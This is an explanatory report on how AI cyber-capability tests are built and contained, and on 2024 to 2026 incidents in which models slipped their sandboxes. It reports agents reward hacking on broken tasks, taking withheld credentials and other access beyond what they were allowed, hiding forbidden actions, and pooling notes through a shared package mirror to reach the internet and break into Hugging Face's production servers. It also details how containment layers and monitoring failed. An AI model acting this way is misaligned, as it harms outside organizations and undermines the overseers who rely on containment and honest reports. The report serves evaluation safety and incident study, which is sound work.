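# Containment and Test Design When AI Models Exceed Expected Capabilities in Evaluations

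## How capability tests are built and contained

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do at its best. Developers run these tests on new models before release, as do public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which examines the most advanced models. The results help developers decide what safeguards a model needs before the public can use it. Many of the tests measure skills that could do harm, such as breaking into computer systems. Measuring that skill requires letting the model use it, so testers give the model practice systems to attack inside closed computer environments.

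In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against real organizations outside the exercise. Judging how much of this was due to the tests and how much to the models requires knowing in detail how the tests were built, which few people outside the field have had reason to learn.

### One task, from prompt to score

Capture-the-flag tasks are a common cyber test, used in human security competitions before AI developers adopted them. The designers hide a string of characters, the flag, somewhere on a computer, and whoever retrieves it passes. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations with this format in February 2025, when it ran its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

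In a typical test, evaluators might describe a fictional company to a model, state that the company's web server holds a flag in a certain format, and ask the model to get it, without specifying a method. A language model alone only produces text and cannot connect to a server, so an agent attempts the task. The agent is the model plus tools such as a command line and a programming language, and it acts over many steps without a person directing each one.

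The harness is the software that turns the model into an agent. It sends the model a prompt, passes on any command in the reply, and returns the result so that the model can write its next reply. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. Two equally capable models can perform very differently in different harnesses, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, attributes capability to the whole engineered system and not to the model alone. A harness can also keep an agent from stopping early. In one set of tests that UK AISI describes in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the harness inserted a message asking the model to carry on whenever it replied without using a tool.

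The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a closed computer environment that the agent is meant to stay inside, while the model itself runs elsewhere. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, UK AISI describes how this works in Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in only the commands that the model has requested. The sandbox may be a container, which is a walled-off part of a computer's operating system, or a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and is more strongly separated from its host.

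A cyber test usually needs at least two machines, because there has to be something to attack. Al-Kaswan and Vízner (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, give a clear example of the layout. Their agent works from a machine running Kali, a version of the Linux operating system stocked with security tools, and a private network connects it to a second machine, the target. (Readers of Inspect's documentation should know that "target" there means the correct answer to a test item, not the machine under attack.)

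In the invented case, the agent examines the web server, finds a weakness, uses it to open a file it should not have access to, and reads the flag. It then submits the flag to the scorer, the program or model that decides whether the agent has passed. The scorer can be very simple. In an example from the documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect*, the agent passes if its answer contains the right string, and it has three attempts and a limit of 30 messages. Al-Kaswan and Vízner wanted a finer measure than pass or fail, so they drew up checkpoints for each challenge from published solutions and had a model judge from the logs how many the agent had reached.

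Each test run produces a transcript that logs the instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' output. UK AISI ran nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. With this much text, testers can have complete transcripts that no person has read.

Capture-the-flag tasks are a limited measure because they are unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing the monitoring that a real intruder would have to get past (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). UK AISI therefore moved toward cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several kinds of operating system and some defensive software. Ranges have the same parts as capture-the-flag tasks, but with more machines and more routes between them.

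### Why testers switch off the safeguards

A publicly released model has usually been trained to decline certain requests, and separate filters called classifiers block activity that resembles misuse. Testers often disable the classifiers, and sometimes they test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safety training. Anthropic says that in its own incidents the classifiers were off but the safety training was in place.

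Evaluators do this because scoring alone does not distinguish a refusal from a failure. When UK AISI read its transcripts, it found that one model had refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. The model delivered most of these refusals through the tool meant for submitting flags, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate therefore reflected both willingness and ability, and the institute concluded that it could not comment on whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had declined.

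A safety decision should be based on what a model is able to do, since an attacker may find a way around its refusals. A developer that tested only the protected product would also learn little about how much the protections were holding back. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, without the classifiers it uses in its products. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI says it did this to estimate the model's maximum ability so that it could design safeguards.

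When a capability test runs without a model's safeguards, the test environment has to provide the protection they would have provided. Anthropic writes that such testing is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and adds that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. Lu (2026) writes in *Safe AI Evaluation* that a product in use keeps all its controls active, while a test deliberately relaxes some of the inner ones, so the outer boundary has to hold without them.

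Testers have not always relied on the boundary alone, though. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concerns a test in which agents had open internet access but were not specifically told to use it only for its intended purpose or to avoid deceiving people. The institute explains that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make them behave as their developers intend) needed such instructions. In effect, the test relied partly on the model's own good conduct for containment, which is awkward because other safeguards had been removed to see what the model could do. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), which gives guidance for tests of this kind, warns against relying solely on prompts or built-in model safeguards.

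### The layers of containment

Containment covers everything that keeps the effects of a test inside the test. UK AISI classifies sandbox isolation by what it restricts: the tools the model can use, its access to the host computer, and its access to the network. Containment also includes the arrangements for monitoring a run and stopping it.

Network limits determine which other machines the sandbox can exchange data with. OpenAI set them separately from the container, and they differed between workloads. Some workloads were meant to have no internet access, while others had restricted browsing or could install software. The company was concerned about uncontrolled outgoing traffic, forbidden destinations, and traffic that nobody could trace to a particular model's actions. Network limits have an advantage over subtler controls because, as Lu points out, a rule that blocks the public internet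 works without any understanding of what the agent is planning. The people who write the rule need not be cleverer than the agent, but they must set it correctly. A misconfiguration is a setting that differs from what the designers believe it to be. In one case at Anthropic, prompts told the models that they had no internet access when they did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the environments.

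Most tests consist of many runs, each a single attempt by an agent at a task, and testers try to keep the runs separate. OpenAI gave each run its own container. If one agent can leave files or notes where another will find them, the agents can pool what they learn and may get past a limit that would have stopped any one of them alone. Sharing also makes the score less reliable, because a run that picks up another run's answer doesn't measure the model's skill. Anything the runs share weakens the separation, whether it is a file store, a password or, where the internet is open, a public website.

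Access rights govern what an agent can do with the accounts and credentials it can reach. ASD recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. Anthropic ran its evaluations on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, and UK AISI kept its agents away from the rest of its own infrastructure. Those measures protected the testers but not anyone else on the internet, where the harm or attempted harm took place in both cases. A statement that a sandbox "held" can therefore be true without covering harm to outsiders, who have the most reason to care.

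Monitoring can help prevent an incident only if it detects the problem while there is still time to intervene. Reading a transcript a week later can only establish what happened. UK AISI acknowledged that its general security monitoring had picked up the strange traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The institute reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by October 2026 it had added live monitoring, tightened internet access and reassessed its test design. Unlike product operators, testers may also want to let a failure continue in a truly closed environment, because what the agent does next is part of what they are testing.

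The last layer of containment is the ability to stop a run. Some stops are automatic. Inspect, for example, lets designers cap messages, tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), time and cost. An emergency stop by a human operator is less routine, and ASD advises organizations to test theirs in advance. Lu explains that stopping an agent may not stop everything it set in motion. The agent may have started other programs, scheduled tasks for later or handed work to other agents, all of which can continue without it. A program may even be set to act when it stops receiving a signal from the agent. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo changes it has already made to another organization's system. Because an emergency stop only limits further damage, it is a poor substitute for the earlier layers.

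### Why the sandbox cannot simply be sealed

Cutting every connection is an obvious remedy, and it works for some tasks. Anthropic reports that most of its cyber evaluations have no internet connection by design. But an agent needs software, much of which comes in packages, bundles of code that programmers download from public registries. UK AISI observed in 2025 that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need. If the designers guess wrong and the sandbox is sealed, the agent may fail because it lacks a package, and its score will reflect the available tools rather than its ability.

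The sandbox in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had unrestricted internet access and allowed any software to be installed. UK AISI also left the internet open in the test it reported in August 2026, so that agents could download tools and conditions resembled those of a capable human attacker. UK AISI describes such choices as common practice.

OpenAI took a more cautious approach. Its containers were meant to fetch packages from an internal mirror, a company-run server that supplies software from the public registries, instead of contacting the registries directly. Workloads that needed web content could use a centrally controlled cache. This sensible design reduces the openings from the whole internet to one or two, but those openings are still programs, which have flaws. A mirror has to accept requests from inside the sandbox and obtain packages from outside,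 so an agent that gains control of it may also gain its outside connection. In July 2026, the mirror became the main way out for OpenAI's agents.

So test designers usually have to decide which connections to allow and how far to trust the software that controls them, rather than whether to connect the test at all.

### Containment and measurement

Any capability test can be judged on containment, meaning whether it kept its effects inside the test environment, and on measurement, meaning whether its score measured what it was meant to measure. A test can be adequate in one respect and not the other, but discussions of the 2026 incidents often conflate the two.

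In the invented task, an agent might submit the right flag because it remembers a published solution from its training data. Nothing would have left the sandbox, but the pass would not show whether the agent can break into a web server. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) addresses this problem with CTF-ABACUS, a method that uses the record of a run to separate real exploitation from shortcuts such as memorization and looking up the flag. A contained test can also produce uninformative failures, as it did with UK AISI's refusing model. An impossible task, one that cannot be solved in the intended way, usually because of a mistake in its construction, has the same problem. Conversely, containment can fail even when the score is valid, for example if an agent breaks into the practice server as the designers intended while a program it started does damage elsewhere.

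The two failures combine when the shortcut lies outside the sandbox. Lu explains why an agent would look there. Unlike ordinary software, an agent that fails a test can change its plan, try another tool or search somewhere else, all within one run. The prompt sets the goal but not the method, and repeated attempts create pressure to find some path that succeeds. If the intended route is blocked, another service or the real internet can help the agent reach the flag. Getting a passing score by a route the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. It spoils the measurement even on a sealed machine, and on a connected one it can also lead to a break-in.

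Containment and realism can conflict. Tight network limits make a test safer but less like the world in which an attacker would operate. Realism can also make a test less safe. Designers of cyber ranges add convincing details to learn what a model can do in real settings, but as Anthropic notes, a realistic-looking target then gives the model no clear evidence that it has left the simulation. The better the imitation, the less a tester can expect the model to notice a real system and stop. Mistaking a real system for a simulated one does not excuse every action the model takes afterward, but a tester who wants realism needs another safeguard, such as an explicit statement of scope, meaning the systems and actions that the test permits.

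### The capability assumption

When designers judge a test's containment and scoring to be adequate, they rely on a capability assumption, which is a belief that the model cannot do certain things. A package mirror is an adequate barrier if the agent cannot find an unknown flaw in it. Separate containers are enough if agents cannot work out how to communicate through a shared service. A scorer that checks only for the right string is adequate if the agent can get the string only by doing the task as intended. Designers may not write these assumptions down or notice that they have made them.

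The published accounts contain examples of such assumptions. In 2025 the main concern behind UK AISI's sandboxing toolkit was that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure, although the institute was already testing deliberate escape and studying defenses against models that might attack their sandboxes. In its later incident report, the institute says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". OpenAI set its controls to balance security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. These judgments about particular models were defensible, but they stayed in force while the models changed. UK AISI has since argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that, across the field, rapid progress in capabilities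 has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk.

Updating the judgment more often would help, but it would not remove the difficulty, which is partly circular. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* recommends matching containment to the risk of the work. This is good advice, but following it requires an estimate of what the model can do, which the test is supposed to supply. Anthropic likewise says that it runs safety tests before release because it does not yet know what the model can do. Earlier models offer some guidance, but they offer the least when a new model improves sharply on them, which is when the test matters most.

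Designers can make the assumption much weaker by disconnecting the cable instead of guarding a mirror, because an agent cannot exploit flaws in software it cannot reach, however good it is at finding them. UK AISI now says evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and should limit in advance how far it could get. Any connection still requires some estimate of what the agent can do with it, but a test without one may not show what the agent can do.

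Some containment failures have causes other than a wrong estimate of a model's ability. Anthropic's models needed no unexpected ability to get out, because they used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, over a connection that was open by mistake. Ability still affects how much harm such a mistake does. A model too weak to use an open connection can run behind one for months without incident, and testers may take the lack of incidents as evidence that the connection is closed.

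## Early reports, 2024 to spring 2026

Evaluators had incidents to learn from before summer 2026. OpenAI reported one in September 2024, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba described another at the end of 2025, and Anthropic reported several in April 2026. The primary documents describe rather different events, though news coverage tended to treat them all as models breaking free. The most important difference is what people had asked each model to do. A model that leaves a sandbox on request has shown that it can, but evaluators can learn whether models will leave unprompted only from cases in which nobody asked them to.

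### A target that failed to start

OpenAI's o1-preview was an early "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem in text before it answers. Its system card (the report a developer publishes on a new model's tests and risks) included an odd result from a capture-the-flag task. The model was supposed to get the flag by breaking into a separate target container, but in one run the container failed to start, which made the task impossible.

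According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*, the model still got the flag because a configuration error let it reach the interface that controlled the test's containers. It then launched a modified copy of the target that revealed the flag. This was reward hacking, since OpenAI had asked the model to solve the challenge, not to repair the test, and had not intended it to control the containers.

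Accounts differ on how far the model got. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test* included a post, apparently by the OpenAI researcher Max Schwarzer, saying that the model "broke out of its host VM", or virtual machine. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) write that it had "essentially escaped its testing environment", but add that the network was apparently isolated, so the model could not easily have reached the outside world. OpenAI maintained that its evaluation infrastructure had stayed secure. Much of this disagreement is about which boundary counts. The model left the part of the test that the designers had set aside for it, but nobody reports that it left the test network. It also found a control that someone had left accessible, rather than defeating a barrier as "broke out" suggests.

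OpenAI called the behavior harmless and within the range of administration and troubleshooting work it expected of such systems, but also saw in it "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful means, such as access and resources. Here, the model's only goal was the flag, and more access helped it reach that goal. The two descriptions are compatible, because the persistence that helps a human engineer restart a broken server becomes a problem when it leads the engineer to use someone else's system.

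OpenAI rated o1's cybersecurity risk as low, so evaluators could not reasonably have attributed the result to exceptional hacking skill and waited for stronger models before worrying about it. The case was a published example, 22 months before the Hugging Face incident, of a broken task and a misconfiguration combining to take a model outside its limits. The post in Tom's Guide called it a favorite moment from the system card, which is understandable, since nobody was hurt and the model had been ingenious. The same kind of flaw turned up again at Anthropic, which reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it found various sandbox misconfigurations its models had used. None of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

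### Cryptocurrency mining during training

On March 7, 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought wide attention to ROME, an agent built by an Alibaba-affiliated team. The developers had already described the episode in their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), which they posted on December 31.

The ROME incident happened during training, although several reports describe it as an escape from a test. The team was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Those attempts run in sandboxes much like the ones evaluators use, so the containment problem is similar. The sandboxes were supposed to confine the agent's activity to its task. The developers had considered cheating on scores, and they built a four-stage filter for their training data partly because badly written checks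 can teach reward hacking. They had not anticipated trouble outside the sandbox.

The first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal network resources and patterns consistent with cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected an ordinary cause, such as a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals and in different runs. The developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent they were training was using tools and running code. They also found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. It had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one instance it had opened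 a remote-access connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud.

None of the task prompts had asked for this, and the tasks did not require it, so ROME is better evidence of what an agent may do unprompted than a requested escape would be. The matching timestamps and logs are also fairly good evidence that the agent, not an intruder, was responsible. Little else is public. The developers' account is a few paragraphs long and omits the number of episodes and what the tasks under way at the time were. Neither the developers nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios.

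The developers' explanation is also incomplete. They call the behaviors "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but an instrumental action has to serve some further end, and it is hard to see how mining cryptocurrency would help an agent finish a programming task. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* argues that ROME did not consciously decide to "go rogue" and that training had led it toward a higher score. It concedes that the trigger for the mining is unclear, and suggests that the training data may have included material on the subject. A forum post took the opposite view in its title, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*. The published facts do not settle the matter. The developers rule out the task prompts as the source of the idea, but it could still have come from something else the agent had read.

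ROME's developers responded by tightening its restrictions and training it on tasks with hidden security pitfalls, paired with examples of safe behavior. But containing an agent does not depend on knowing its motive. Whatever its reason, ROME was able to mine cryptocurrency because its sandbox did not confine it.

### An escape that the test requested

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The best-known passage in its system card, which Anthropic published on April 7, 2026, concerns an earlier version of the model that staff were already using inside the company. During a behavioral test, this version had access to a secured sandbox computer. The designers meant the computer to reach only a small number of predetermined services, though people often describe it as having no internet connection. A simulated user then instructed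 the model to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher running the evaluation.

The model succeeded at both, gaining broad internet access and emailing the researcher. It then posted details of its exploit on several websites that were hard to find but technically public, which the simulated user had not requested. Anthropic calls this concerning and interprets it as the model's attempt to demonstrate its success.

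Retellings often blur the distinction between what the model was told to do and what it did on its own. An AFP story from July, carried in ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), mentions the email but not that the test had called for it. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026), which proposes a way of verifying sandboxes before use, says the model emailed someone outside the exercise "without instruction" and tried to conceal the evidence. According to Anthropic, the recipient was running the test and the message was part of the assignment. Anthropic does report that early versions of the model attempted concealment, but in other incidents.

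The email shows that the model could defeat a network limit its testers had thought adequate, which is a serious finding whether or not they had asked it to try. The evidence that the model did things no one had requested comes from the public posting and from less famous incidents in the same system card. In several of these, early versions searched for credentials and obtained access that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, occasionally after a warning not to work around an obstacle. In another, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations that anyone at the company was running. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions took actions they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them.

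Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness, a word it says it uses loosely, without implying much about how the model reasons. After investigating, it was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete the tasks people gave it by unacceptable means, and had not been pursuing a hidden goal. But Anthropic also found patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation in the model's internal activity during the cover-ups, which it took to mean that the early versions were aware of the deception.

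After its escape, the model did not demonstrate any ability to reach Anthropic's internal services or its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights were on a separate system. However, anyone who came across the posts could have read about a working exploit.

Anthropic admitted that it had not known how much risk these early versions posed when it first used them internally, which is more worrying for evaluators. The incidents occurred during long working sessions on networked computers, which its automated audits had trouble imitating. Mythos Preview looked safer than its predecessor in tests of propensity, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic called it the company's best-aligned model so far but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put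 clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the expert for harder climbs. A good behavioral record is therefore a poor reason for test designers to relax containment if the model has also become much more capable.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, collected cases of this kind for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for the assessment. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, and METR adds new ones as it finds them.

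Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own capability evaluations, and another 24 came from public documents. METR searched those documents with a language-model agent and kept every incident described in enough detail. Twenty-one of these incidents were from recent Anthropic system cards, including 13 from the Mythos Preview card, and three were from an OpenAI blog post. The companies taking part in the assessment contributed the last two cases anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

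METR graded each case on deception and on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its remit. The tiers correspond to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and Claude Opus 4.7 placed each case within its tier. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself, so a second grader from another developer would be a useful check. Twenty-five cases had elements of both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if the companies had applied it.

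The catalogue is good evidence that such behavior occurs in more than one developer's models, but it provides very little evidence of how often. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and picked the most interesting after a quick review. The public cases depend on what developers choose to disclose. Nearly half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards, but this may only reflect how much Anthropic documents, and a company that published nothing would appear to have had no incidents. The catalogue omits the o1 case and ROME, although both were public. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

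A rate also needs a denominator, the number of runs in which something could have gone wrong, and the catalogue has none. Anthropic does give a rate for cover-ups. Its monitoring found clear instances in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. Those transcripts include a great deal of ordinary work, and the figure counts only the cases that the monitoring detected. Capability tests are deliberately hard, and METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" resorted to deceptive or overreaching actions. Evaluators also run their tasks many times. If one run in a thousand went out of bounds, a set the size of UK AISI's 6,390 attempts would contain about six such runs.

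After the Hugging Face incident, METR called on companies to log all such cases systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### What evaluators could have expected

By May 2026 it was reasonable to expect that an agent under test would find and use a misconfiguration, particularly if its task was broken. o1, a far weaker model, had already done so, and ROME had gone outside its sandbox even though its task gave it no reason to. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper about the Mythos system card from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, had already urged policymakers to consider what a capable model will do with "a difficult goal, some autonomy, and imperfectly enforced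 constraints". Cyber evaluations put models in much the same conditions.

Evaluators also had reason to doubt they would notice such incidents in time. A cloud provider's firewall raised the alarm over ROME, and the researcher in the Mythos test learned of the escape from an email the model sent.

It was less clear whether a properly built sandbox would hold. Outside testers had found an early version of Mythos Preview highly capable of escaping through known flaws and misconfigurations. In a harder test, with a correctly configured sandbox and up-to-date software, it found no new way out. The system card describes the outside results as a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package mirror.

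I think the early reports gave much less warning of attacks on other organizations. The o1 model apparently stayed on an isolated network. ROME connected to an outside computer, but the harm its developers describe, diverted processors and legal exposure, fell on them. Mythos Preview published material on other people's websites, but Anthropic does not report that it broke into them. In May, METR was concerned about "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It thought that the agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small one, and it expected more robust versions to become substantially more plausible within months. That warning was about agents getting out of their developers' control, so a tester who took it seriously might still have thought of the developer as the main potential victim.

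## The OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face

METR's May warning concerned agents getting loose inside the companies that build them. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber test broke into OpenAI's own research systems, but by then they had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. From July 11 to 13, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers, which serve its users. OpenAI did not recognize its part in this until July 20.

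Both companies have published detailed accounts, which together show that people at OpenAI noticed some of the problem three times before the break-in: in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Work continued after the first two times. After the third, it resumed within two days, once staff had repaired the fault they had found.

### One permitted connection

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. The runs took place in separate containers with no direct internet access. The only permitted connection was to an internal package mirror, which ran JFrog's Artifactory package store on OpenAI's own servers. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated".

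The isolation depended on agents being able to use the store only to obtain packages. The store had to fetch nothing else for them, and they had to be unable to reach each other through it. Both conditions failed, for different reasons.

Agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the store's software, some of them previously unknown. To start communicating, they needed only the store credential that OpenAI had given to many workloads, which let an agent leave a file where other agents would find it. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the agents built their first message board this way "without exploiting a vulnerability". It does not say whether anyone had noticed that the credential allowed this.

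The security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the arrangement bad design. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but let them all reach a shared component with network access. Horatau argues that designers of a modern sandbox should assume someone will eventually get through it and add further barriers to limit the damage.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents combined several unknown flaws to get past it. This is a fair defense of the first escape, because nobody can patch a flaw they don't know exists. It became weaker after agents first reached the internet through the store in May. The flaw they used in July was new, but agents had already escaped through the store. The defense is also a poor explanation for the message board, which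 came from a permission OpenAI had granted.

### Blocked tasks in May

The problem began in training, which used the same container system and package store as the tests. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet access and could not open the files. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to use the store to get outside. The attempt failed, but the agent wrote a file to the store in the process.

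OpenAI describes this as something it reconstructed later, and gives no sign that anyone noticed on the day. The activity may have started before May 8, since the table of events at the end of the technical report lists April 20 as the date agents first wrote a file to the store.

On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database file that it needed for its task. It reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own, and the store gradually became a message board.

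By May 26, agents were using the store to reach the internet, which the first agent had tried and failed to do. They had relied partly on what others had posted on the message board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. This was the first warning that a person is known to have seen, and it included both failures that mattered in July.

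OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say what it did with the observation. Training continued. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, the company started training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model on June 11. Its agents could use the same store and read what earlier agents had left there. This appears to be the research model that drove the July intrusion. OpenAI confirms that the model trained while the board and the unintended internet access existed.

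Because the warning in May was missed, the leak stayed open for longer and a new model spent part of its training in an environment where getting around the limits worked. OpenAI later found that some of its models had earned rewards in training after using unintended routes of this kind, which can reinforce the behavior.

Agents had also misused Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the break-in. On May 26, agents working through OpenAI's web cache found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally made public. They used the tokens to create a repository on the platform and set up a small program there that relayed web requests. OpenAI says this happened in an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence of a connection to the July incident.

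### An alert, an outage and a restart

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package store. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something in the research environment was probing many machines for open services. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network.

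The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have taken the alert for a false alarm because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. But the agents were permitted to attack only the practice programs in ExploitGym, and the responders had found them moving through the network by using the store, which was part of the barrier around the agents. This decision is the hardest in the chronology to defend because the people making it already knew the essential facts.

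The run went on for another week, with the agents still controlling the store and exchanging credentials and results. Late on July 4, their activity became so heavy that the store stopped working.

The outage got a fuller response than the alert had, perhaps because it interrupted other people's work. On July 5, responders who were restoring the service found an unauthorized administrator account and other changes showing that someone had taken over the store. They took the store offline, preserved its data and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, OpenAI closed the route the agents had used to gain control, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, and restricted the requests that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Rebuilding the store wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

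OpenAI says that the board's existence and the significance of agents communicating with each other "were not apparent" at that point to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it on June 27. That information had not reached the people deciding whether to restart.

Restarting was an understandable decision given what those leaders knew. They had found a compromised server, fixed it and told the vendor, as a company normally would after an intrusion. But this intrusion came from the test itself, which was about to run again with new agents that would face the same unsolvable tasks and still depend on the store. According to OpenAI's table of events, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on July 6. An attempt just after midnight on July 8 succeeded, less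 than two days after the rebuilt store came online.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying summary, published the same day, it writes that they "should have", and the chronology supports the summary's wording. OpenAI also concedes in the summary that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings, and passed them on, contributed to the incident.

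### The intrusion

On July 8, agents found a different way to leave messages in the rebuilt store, and a new message board formed. Many of the agents using it were stuck on ExploitGym tasks. They inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets or solutions related to the test.

The agents went through other people's systems on the way to Hugging Face. On July 9, an agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. The application, which anyone could reach without logging in, ran a related cyber test called CyberGym. The agent found nothing there that helped with its task, but the application became a base for later attacks. Modal says its own platform remained secure. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

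Early on July 11, agents got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose passwords and keys. That afternoon they ran their first command on a production server. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of a single system to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 production servers and had complete control of at least one. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. On July 13 they altered a private code repository and proposed merging a change into the company's software, but the proposal closed without a merge.

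They used only a small part of this access. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, according to the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on July 27, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). All five had names and files that suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean.

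This pattern fits agents that were pursuing something connected with the test and little else. It is weaker evidence about how safe the situation was, because agents holding those credentials could have done far more damage. Hugging Face had to treat them like any other intruder, so it rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. The agents also made some private material public by moving data, only some of it encrypted, through public repositories on the platform.

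An experimental research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part, with its classifiers off and other safeguards reduced. One Sol agent repeated an attack that the research model had developed and ran code on another Hugging Face server. Another Sol agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Sol's role was small, but because it took part, the peculiarities of an unreleased prototype cannot fully explain the incident.

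### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was revealed by a combination of security signals that its monitoring sorts through with a language model. The company then tried to have leading commercial models analyze the attacker's logs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually take days.

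Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, apparently using software built for security research, but it did not know which model the system used. It mentioned two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated and an open-weight model without restrictions, but did not mention a developer's own safety test.

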